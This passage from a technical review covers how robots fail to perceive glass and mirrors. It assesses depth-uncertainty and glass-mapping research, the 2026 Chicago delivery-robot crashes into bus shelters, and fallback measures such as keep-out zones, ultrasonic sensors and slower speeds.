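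Depth estimates that are 10% too large across a whole region are still smooth and plausible, as are estimates that give the depth of the background seen through a glass. The test scores only the depth, so the uncertainty may have risen in these regions even though the depth stayed wrong.

### Does the uncertainty help an arm?

Cao and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates in three tasks. For pose estimation, which finds an object's position and orientation, they picked more 3D points from pixels with low uncertainty. For grasping, they used AnyGrasp, a network that proposes and scores gripper positions, and multiplied each score by the confidence at the centre of the grasp. They tested grasping on GraspNet-Trans and on a real arm, which cleared 20 scenes of five objects each.

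| Depth used | Poses within 10° and 5 cm | Grasp precision, GraspNet-Trans | Successful grasps, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | 25.4% | 15.9% | 54.4% |
| Repaired depth | 36.7% | 23.1% | 76.7% |
| Repaired depth and uncertainty | 39.7% | 24.0% | 70.3% |

The repaired depth accounts for most of the improvement in every task. Adding the uncertainty brought a small gain in the first two tasks, and the gain in pose estimation is about as large as the variation between training runs. On the real arm, the success rate fell when the uncertainty was added, although with 20 scenes that could be chance. Accurate depth at a point does not guarantee a stable grasp there. In one failure, the arm chose an unstable grasp on an off-centre part of an object made of several materials, where the network was most certain.

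None of these tests measures whether the arm hits something as it moves. On GraspNet-Trans, a grasp counts as correct only if the gripper's final position passes a collision check against the known object models, but the check does not cover the arm's path. The trials on the real arm were scored by successful grasps and cleared objects, so the arm could brush against a neighbouring glass and still succeed by both measures.

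This uncertainty may be more useful for avoiding collisions than for choosing grasps. A planner could treat each pixel whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold as a missing reading, and not use it to mark space as free. The uncertainty would need to be high on the glass, but would not need to match the error in centimetres. The threshold would have to apply to the raw values, not those Cao and colleagues rescaled within each image for the tasks above. They did not test such a planner, and the results on GraspNet-Trans suggest that it would still accept many wrong depths.

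Cao and colleagues name several other limits. Stacked transparent objects remain difficult because the network outputs only one depth per pixel. The network takes 226 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, which is fast enough to check a scene before planning but too slow to steer a quickly moving arm. They also describe their methods for using the uncertainty as heuristic.

### Collision tests with real arms

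*Robo3R* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested obstacle avoidance directly. Its network replaces the depth camera. It takes one or two colour images and the arm's joint angles, and outputs 3D points in metres relative to the robot's base. The arm helps to set the scale and the camera's position, because the program has each joint's position and can find the joint in the image. The training set has four million synthetic frames and includes glass objects with varied refraction and frosting.

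They gave the points to cuRobo, a motion planner, and counted the trials in which the arm avoided the obstacles.

| Obstacles | Depth camera | Robo3R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Transparent or reflective | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Thin | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The depth camera succeeded in every trial with ordinary obstacles, so the material and shape of the others probably caused its failures. But five trials with each method are too few to show how much better the network is on glass. If the camera and the network were equally likely to succeed, their six successes in ten trials would be split at least this unevenly about half the time. Adding the thin obstacles gives 4 successes in 10 for the camera and 9 in 10 for the network. A difference that large would occur by chance only about 6% of the time, but results with thin rods are weak evidence about glass.

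Yang and colleagues do not separate failures caused by missing depth from those caused by wrong depth, so the result does not show whether treating unknown space more cautiously would have been enough. Robo3R outputs no uncertainty, so the planner had no warning from the network in the one failed trial with a transparent or reflective obstacle.

A pipeline for laboratory glassware avoids depth maps altogether. Ding, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From Transparent Labware Segmentation to Collision Avoidance*, rely on the outlines of vessels, which are easier to see than their surfaces. As the arm moves, a network outlines each vessel in the images from a camera on the arm. The program finds the centre of each outline and draws a line from the camera through it. With camera positions Cᵢ and unit directions dᵢ, it estimates the vessel's centre as the point p that minimises

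Σ |(I − dᵢdᵢᵀ)(p − Cᵢ)|²,

which is the sum of the squared distances from p to the lines. It then places a cube around that point, large enough to enclose the vessel with room to spare, and the planner keeps the arm out of the cube.

The estimated centres were off by 3.8 cm on average and 6.05 cm at worst, mostly in depth. These errors are larger than the margin in the earlier example, but Ding and colleagues measured them against known positions and made the cubes big enough to cover them. For a glass 8 cm wide, a 6 cm error requires a cube that extends at least 10 cm from the estimated centre in every direction. The cube takes up a lot of table space, but it protects the glass even when its exact shape and depth are unknown.

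The arm reached its goal without contact in 14 of 15 trials. It succeeded in all ten trials with one or two vessels and in four of the five with three vessels. With so few trials, the 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from under 1% to about 32%. The trials included no comparison with a depth camera, so the number of collisions the method prevented is unknown.

The outlines and cubes protect only the vessels that the network detects. Ding and colleagues trained it on 3,485 images of 21 kinds of glassware, and a laboratory could add its own. But if the network misses a beaker, the planner receives no cube for it and treats the space as free, just as it would if a depth camera had measured the bench behind the glass.

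## Mobile robots and glass walls: the Chicago bus-shelter crashes

Unlike a robot arm in a laboratory, a delivery robot works around glass that its operators did not choose. In March 2026, delivery robots from two companies broke the glass of Chicago bus shelters within three days. Neither company attributes its crash to a depth network in its public statements. The crashes are evidence of a broader problem called common-mode failure, in which several sensors miss the same pane for the same reason.

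### Two crashes in three days

On Sunday 22 March, a Serve Robotics robot named Nasir drove into a bus shelter in the West Town neighbourhood. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* describes security footage of the robot rolling straight into the side panel. On Tuesday 24 March, a Coco Robotics robot broke a shelter in Old Town. The city confirmed that both robots hit the glass first, not the frame. Serve reported no injuries, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows delivery robot crash into CTA bus shelter in West Town* (2026), and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1568* (2026) records the same for Coco.

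Serve later said that all three of its sensor systems had missed the glass wall at the same time, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass* (2026). Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, said in *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), published by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab, that when one sensor fails, the others usually catch the failure, and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's own video.

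Coco's crash had a different immediate cause. Carl Hansen, its head of government relations, said that dull light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had then chosen to go through the shelter to get around a post. Hansen said this "was not a sensor malfunction". Both statements can be true, because a working sensor can still fail to detect clean glass. A self-test for broken sensors would therefore give no warning.

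Human supervision may not have been an independent check either. A person always monitors Coco's robots, whereas Serve's largely drive themselves. But a remote operator sees the street through the robot's cameras, and can't see a pane that doesn't show up in the video.

Both companies made changes that work even if the robot can't detect the glass. Serve's robots now slow down near bus shelters, and Coco told its operators never to drive through one, even if the way looks clear. Serve also said it had improved how its software interprets places with glass and was updating its next generation of hardware. It has not published test results for these improvements.

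### Why three sensors may be little better than one

Kashani compared Serve's design to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each layer covers the holes in the others. This works well if the layers fail in different situations. Suppose each of three sensors misses 1% of panes. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same pane once in a million. But if half of each sensor's misses occur on panes so clean that all three miss them, the robot misses one pane in 200, which is 5,000 times as often.

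Glass makes the second case more likely because cameras and lidar both depend on light, and a clean pane lets most of it through. The robotics researcher Vijay Kumar told GRASP Lab that winter dirt and snow make shelters easier to detect, and that rain can wash the glass clear again. A change in the weather can therefore weaken several sensors at once.

In its statements, Serve does not name its three sensor systems or say what each one recorded. The sensors may have received no signal from the glass, or a weak one that the software discarded as noise. Better software could recover a weak signal, but if there was none, the robots would need a different kind of sensor.

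### A braking rule that never fires

Like the drone in the earlier example, a robot that receives only the depth of the wall behind a pane can brake too late, even if its braking rule includes a margin for uncertainty. Suppose a robot moves at 1.5 m/s towards a clean pane 3 m away, with a wall 8 m away behind it. The robot takes 0.3 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², so its stopping distance is

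s = vt + v²/(2a) = 1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5²/(2 × 2) ≈ 1.0 m.

The program brakes when the measured depth D falls to the stopping distance plus a margin for uncertainty:

D ≤ s + kσ

Here σ is the stated uncertainty and k is a safety factor. If σ is 0.1 m and k is 3, the robot should brake when D reaches 1.3 m. But the depth map shows the wall instead of the pane.

| Time | True distance to the pane | Measured depth | What happens |
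|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 m | 8.0 m | The robot keeps driving |
| 1.0 s | 1.5 m | 6.5 m | The robot keeps driving |
| 1.3 s | 1.0 m | 6.0 m | Last chance to brake in time |
| 2.0 s | 0 m | 5.0 m | The robot hits the pane at full speed |

The rule never triggers braking, because the estimated depth is still 5 m when the robot hits the glass. To stop in time, the robot would have to brake at an estimated depth of 6 m, which requires a margin of 5 m, equal to the distance between the pane and the wall. With k = 3, the stated uncertainty would have to be about 1.7 m instead of 0.1 m.

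Raising k to 50 would give the same margin, but the robot would also brake 6 m before every ordinary wall whose depth estimate had the same stated uncertainty. Widening the margin in proportion to the uncertainty helps only if the uncertainty is higher on the glass than on other surfaces.

### Adding the missing glass to the map

One remedy is to correct the depth before the planner uses it. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines a depth camera with the single-image network Depth Anything 3. The network often predicts the shape of a glass door well but gives only relative depth, so the program has to find the scale and shift from the camera's readings, some of which are wrong.

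Their program divides the image into patches. It repeatedly picks a few random pixels in a patch, computes the scale and shift that fit them, and applies these to the whole image. It keeps the scale and shift that give the smallest total absolute error against the sensor's readings.

This works as long as most of the readings are correct. Suppose the network has the right shape, and the sensor reads 5 m too far on 30 of 100 pixels, all on glass. A fit that is correct on the other 70 pixels has a total error of 30 × 5 = 150 m. A fit shifted back 5 m to match the false readings has a total error of 70 × 5 = 350 m, so the program keeps the correct fit. If the glass covers 70 pixels, the totals swap and the program chooses the wrong fit. Zheng and colleagues report this failure on large panes with false readings, and a robot close to a glass wall is likely to have such a view.

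The test used 917 indoor images, and the true depth of each pane was computed from points on its frame. On the 316 images with the worst sensor errors, the average relative error was 17.2%, compared with 32.3% when the scale and shift were fitted to all the sensor readings at once. These averages cover the whole image, so they do not show how accurately the method places the glass. The method fails when Depth Anything 3 predicts the depth of the background instead of the pane.

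The navigation test was much smaller. Zheng and colleagues filmed the lobbies of two campus buildings with a phone and planned a path through a map of one of them. The path planned with the original depth went through closed glass doors, while the one planned with the corrected depth went around them. No robot drove either path, so the study could not count collisions. It also did not measure how much free space the method wrongly marked as blocked.

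GlassGuard, the system by Guo and colleagues, measures false obstacles. It uses a camera to find the glass and lidar to find the frame around it, then adds a flat surface to the map. The hardest part is choosing the right frame, since a post behind the glass can look like part of the frame.

To reject bad choices, GlassGuard works out which way the pane faces without using depth. Two points on the pane's top edge in the image define two rays, r and r′, from the camera. The real edge must lie in the plane through both rays, whose normal is n = r × r′. If the edge is horizontal, it is also perpendicular to gravity g, so its direction must be

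d = n × g.

The program compares this direction with that of the surface it built from the lidar points. For a pane of length L metres (at least 1 m), it accepts a difference of up to 0.75 × arcsin(1/L), with this tolerance kept between 5° and 30°. A 4 m pane can therefore be off by about 11°, which moves its ends by less than 40 cm if it turns about its centre. The check does not detect a pane that faces the right way at the wrong distance, so the program also tests whether the surface still lines up with the glass in later images.

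Guo and colleagues recorded more than an hour of driving in nine indoor and outdoor scenes, over 2.1 km in total, and divided the space into voxels 1 m wide. The table compares two versions of GlassGuard with Zheng and colleagues' method and with MonoGlass3D, a network that predicts glass surfaces from one image. A false voxel is free space that the map marks as occupied.

| Method | Glass mapped at any time | Glass mapped from at least 5 m away | Glass within 2 m that is in the current map | False voxels per frame |
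|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlassGuard, panoramic camera | 85.2% | 71.4% | 89.1% | 15.3 |
| GlassGuard, ordinary camera | 82.1% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 16.7 |
| MonoGlass3D | 61.0% | 34.6% | 98.1% | 290.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 44.4% | 28.0% | 83.1% | 85.4 |

GlassGuard finds more of the glass, finds it earlier and blocks far less free space. The comparison is a little unfair to Zheng and colleagues, who designed their method for a depth camera rather than the lidar points used here. MonoGlass3D covers the most glass near the robot, but only by filling the map with false obstacles.

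The 89.1% figure also overstates how safe the map is. A piece of glass counts as mapped if the map marks a neighbouring voxel, so the obstacle can be a metre or more out of place. With voxels half as wide, the figure falls to 81.3%.

GlassGuard's own checks cause some of the gaps. In a test on four scenes, removing the check against later images raised the coverage of glass within 2 m from 91.7% to 97.1%, because the check sometimes deletes real panes. Guo and colleagues report that most gaps close, typically after two to five frames. At 0.73 s per frame, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel between 2 and 5.5 m in that time, far enough to reach the pane.

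Guo and colleagues replayed the recorded drives through each method, so none of the methods steered the robot, and they did not count collisions. Their examples show planned paths that cross real glass without GlassGuard and avoid it with GlassGuard, but they do not present these examples as a measured success rate.

### Using the echo from the glass

An older method, *TOPGN* (Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, 2024), looks for glass in the lidar signal itself. It uses the strong echo that glass returns where a beam hits it head on. An upright pane produces a bright spot at the height of the lidar and almost nothing above or below it, while an opaque wall is bright at all heights.

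The program sorts the echoes into three layers by height. It marks a spot as glass if the middle layer's intensity is within a set range and the other two layers' intensities are below a third of that range's maximum. It then draws a short line through the spot at right angles to the beam, and the planner treats the space behind the line as blocked. The program runs about 50 times a second on a laptop processor, so it can react much sooner than a map that takes seconds to update.

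Weerakoon and colleagues drove a small robot through five scenes with glass, plastic sheets or mirrors, ten times per scene with each method. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without hitting anything or freezing. TOPGN succeeded in 41 of 50 runs, compared with 2 of 50 for the same planner without it and 11 of 50 for the best of the other methods tested. They did not score collisions and freezing separately or count false obstacles. TOPGN sometimes failed because its line extended across an open door, which made the robot freeze in a narrow passage.

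The method can miss glass closer than about 1.5 m, because the lidar can miss objects at that range. It can also miss tilted or sharply curved panes, whose bright spot may lie outside the middle layer or not appear consistently. But the results show that a lidar can receive a usable signal from glass even when a robot using a standard planner drives into it. Serve's robot hit its panel almost straight on, the angle at which glass returns the strongest lidar echo, but Serve has not said whether lidar was one of the three systems.

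### Learning how close the robot will come

Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2025) found in *MonoMPC* that depth from Depth Anything V2 was too inaccurate for planning among obstacles. Instead of correcting the depth map, they trained a second network to predict the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle during a planned sequence of movements. The network receives the estimated depth and the planned movements, and it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for that distance.

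The planner then prefers movements that are unlikely to bring an obstacle within the robot's radius. If μ is 0.6 m, σ is 0.2 m and the radius is 0.3 m, the probability of a collision is about 7%. With σ = 0.05 m it is practically zero, so a change in σ alone can determine whether the robot drives on.

Training normally constrains σ only weakly, because nobody can measure the correct uncertainty for a single drive. Sharma and colleagues added a second loss that penalises the network when the risk computed from μ and σ misclassifies a safe path as a collision or a collision as a safe path. The table shows results from 60 runs per method among cardboard boxes. The standard planner is the widely used ROS navigation software, which works directly from the estimated depth.

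| Method | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| MonoMPC | 6.6% | 0% |
| MonoMPC without the second loss | 28.3% | 0% |
| MonoMPC without uncertainty | 41.5% | 0% |
| Standard planner, limit 0.5 m/s | 25% | 51.6% |
| Standard planner, limit 1 m/s | 48.3% | 48.3% |

This is good evidence that uncertainty estimates can prevent collisions when training ties them to the decision that uses them. The comparison with the standard planner is less clear, because MonoMPC averaged only 0.32 m/s and the planner with the 1 m/s limit averaged 0.73 m/s. Sharma and colleagues do not count false obstacles, but the robot never got stuck, so it probably did not detect many.

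None of the obstacles was glass, and the training labels came from a lidar, which can miss glass. For example, a training path might run straight ahead for 5 m, through a clean pane 3 m away, with a wall at 8 m. If the lidar measures only the wall, the path will be labelled as 3 m clear of every obstacle. The second loss would reinforce the mistake, because its labels come from the same lidar.

### When adding depth makes a judgement worse

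A robot might use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to judge whether a path is safe. *When Depth Lies* tests such models on scenes with mirrors and other reflective surfaces. Its benchmark, MIRA-Bench, has 14,140 questions about 1,011 images, each paired with a depth map. One group of questions is about whether moving in a given direction risks a collision.

The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the collision questions with different inputs. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

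| Input | Correct answers on collision risk |
|---|---|
| Image only | 52.6% |
| Image and depth map | 36.0% |
| Image with the mirror marked | 45.7% |
| Image and depth map with the mirror marked | 38.3% |

Adding the depth map removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing. People scored slightly higher with the same depth maps (91.5%) than without them (90.2%), so the maps did not make the questions unanswerable. The model seems to have relied on readings that people knew to discount.

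Marking the mirror did not solve the problem. A safer design might delete the depth inside the marked area before the model receives it, as ClearGrasp does for transparent objects, but the benchmark does not test this. The comparison of inputs covers only one model, so the drop may differ for others. Adding depth did not hurt that model on every task, since its answers on whether an object was within reach improved slightly, from 57.2% to 61.4%.

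The questions are about still images, and no robot acted on the answers. The benchmark also leaves out images in which the reflection fills the whole view, as can happen when a robot is close to a large mirror.

### Fallbacks for vehicles and drones

An operator cannot assume that any of these methods will find every pane, so some protection has to work when they all miss one.

**Driving more slowly** is the easiest change, and Serve made it within weeks. It makes a crash less forceful, because a robot at 0.5 m/s has a ninth of the energy it has at 1.5 m/s. It also gives the robot more time to brake after a late detection. If a sensor first detects the pane from 0.5 m away, the robot in the braking example can stop in time at 0.9 m/s, but at 1.5 m/s it is still moving at more than 1.4 m/s when it hits the glass. Driving slowly doesn't prevent a crash if no sensor detects the pane.

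**Keep-out zones** prevent the crash without requiring the robot to detect the glass. Coco's rule for its operators is a simple version. Bus shelters suit this approach because they stay in one place and the city knows where they are. But a newly installed glass door or a pane leaning against a van would not be on the map, and the robot must locate itself accurately enough to stay outside the zone. A larger service area also requires more mapping. In December 2026, CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reported that Serve was adding three more neighbourhoods.

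Ultrasonic sensors use sound, which bounces off glass however clear it is, so they avoid the weakness that cameras and lidar share on clear glass. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student who is developing such a sensor, told GRASP Lab that it gives only a coarse depth map but can still show that something is in the way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia already combine ultrasonic sensors with cameras and lidar, and drive at up to 5 mph (2.2 m/s).

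Weerakoon and colleagues argue that ultrasonic sensors have too short a range to avoid collisions in real time. That depends on speed. With the same delay and brakes as before, a robot needs 1.0 m to stop from 1.5 m/s and 1.9 m from 5 mph, so a sensor with a range of 2 m would be enough at the lower speed and barely enough at the higher one. The angle also matters, because a smooth pane reflects sound away from a sensor that faces it obliquely, much as it does a lidar beam.

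**Touching the surface** is the most direct way to check whether something solid is there. A slow ground robot can use a soft bumper that stops the motors on contact. At walking pace this is a last resort, because the robot has already reached the glass when the bumper responds.

When a detector finds glass but the depth map shows open space, the cautious choice is to treat the suspected glass as solid. How likely the glass must be before the robot avoids it depends on how much worse a broken pane is than a detour. If it is 100 times as bad, the robot should avoid any area with more than a 1% chance of being glass. Such a low threshold will also block many open doorways. Weerakoon and colleagues found that robots using image-based glass detectors often froze because the detectors had marked free space as glass. The rule also doesn't help with glass that the detector misses. On two standard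 test sets, GlassGuard's detector found 83% and 92% of the glass pixels.

For a ground robot on known streets, keep-out zones combined with ultrasonic sensing look like the best protection. The zones cover the fixed glass the operator knows about, and the sensor can detect some of the rest. Driving more slowly makes both more reliable, but deliveries take longer.

Drones have fewer options because, as Sharma and colleagues note, lidar is often too heavy or uses too much power for a small aircraft, which leaves cameras as the main source of depth. Ultrasonic sensors are light, but a drone usually needs more room to stop. The drone in the earlier example, braking at 3 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay, needs 2.4 m to stop from 3 m/s. With a sensor range of 2 m, it would have to fly at no more than about 2.6 m/s.

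Guo and colleagues list recent research on both alternatives for drones. One method combines ultrasonic and time-of-flight sensing, and the other confirms suspected glass by touching it. A drone that touches glass needs protected propellers and a slow approach, so it must first identify where glass might be.
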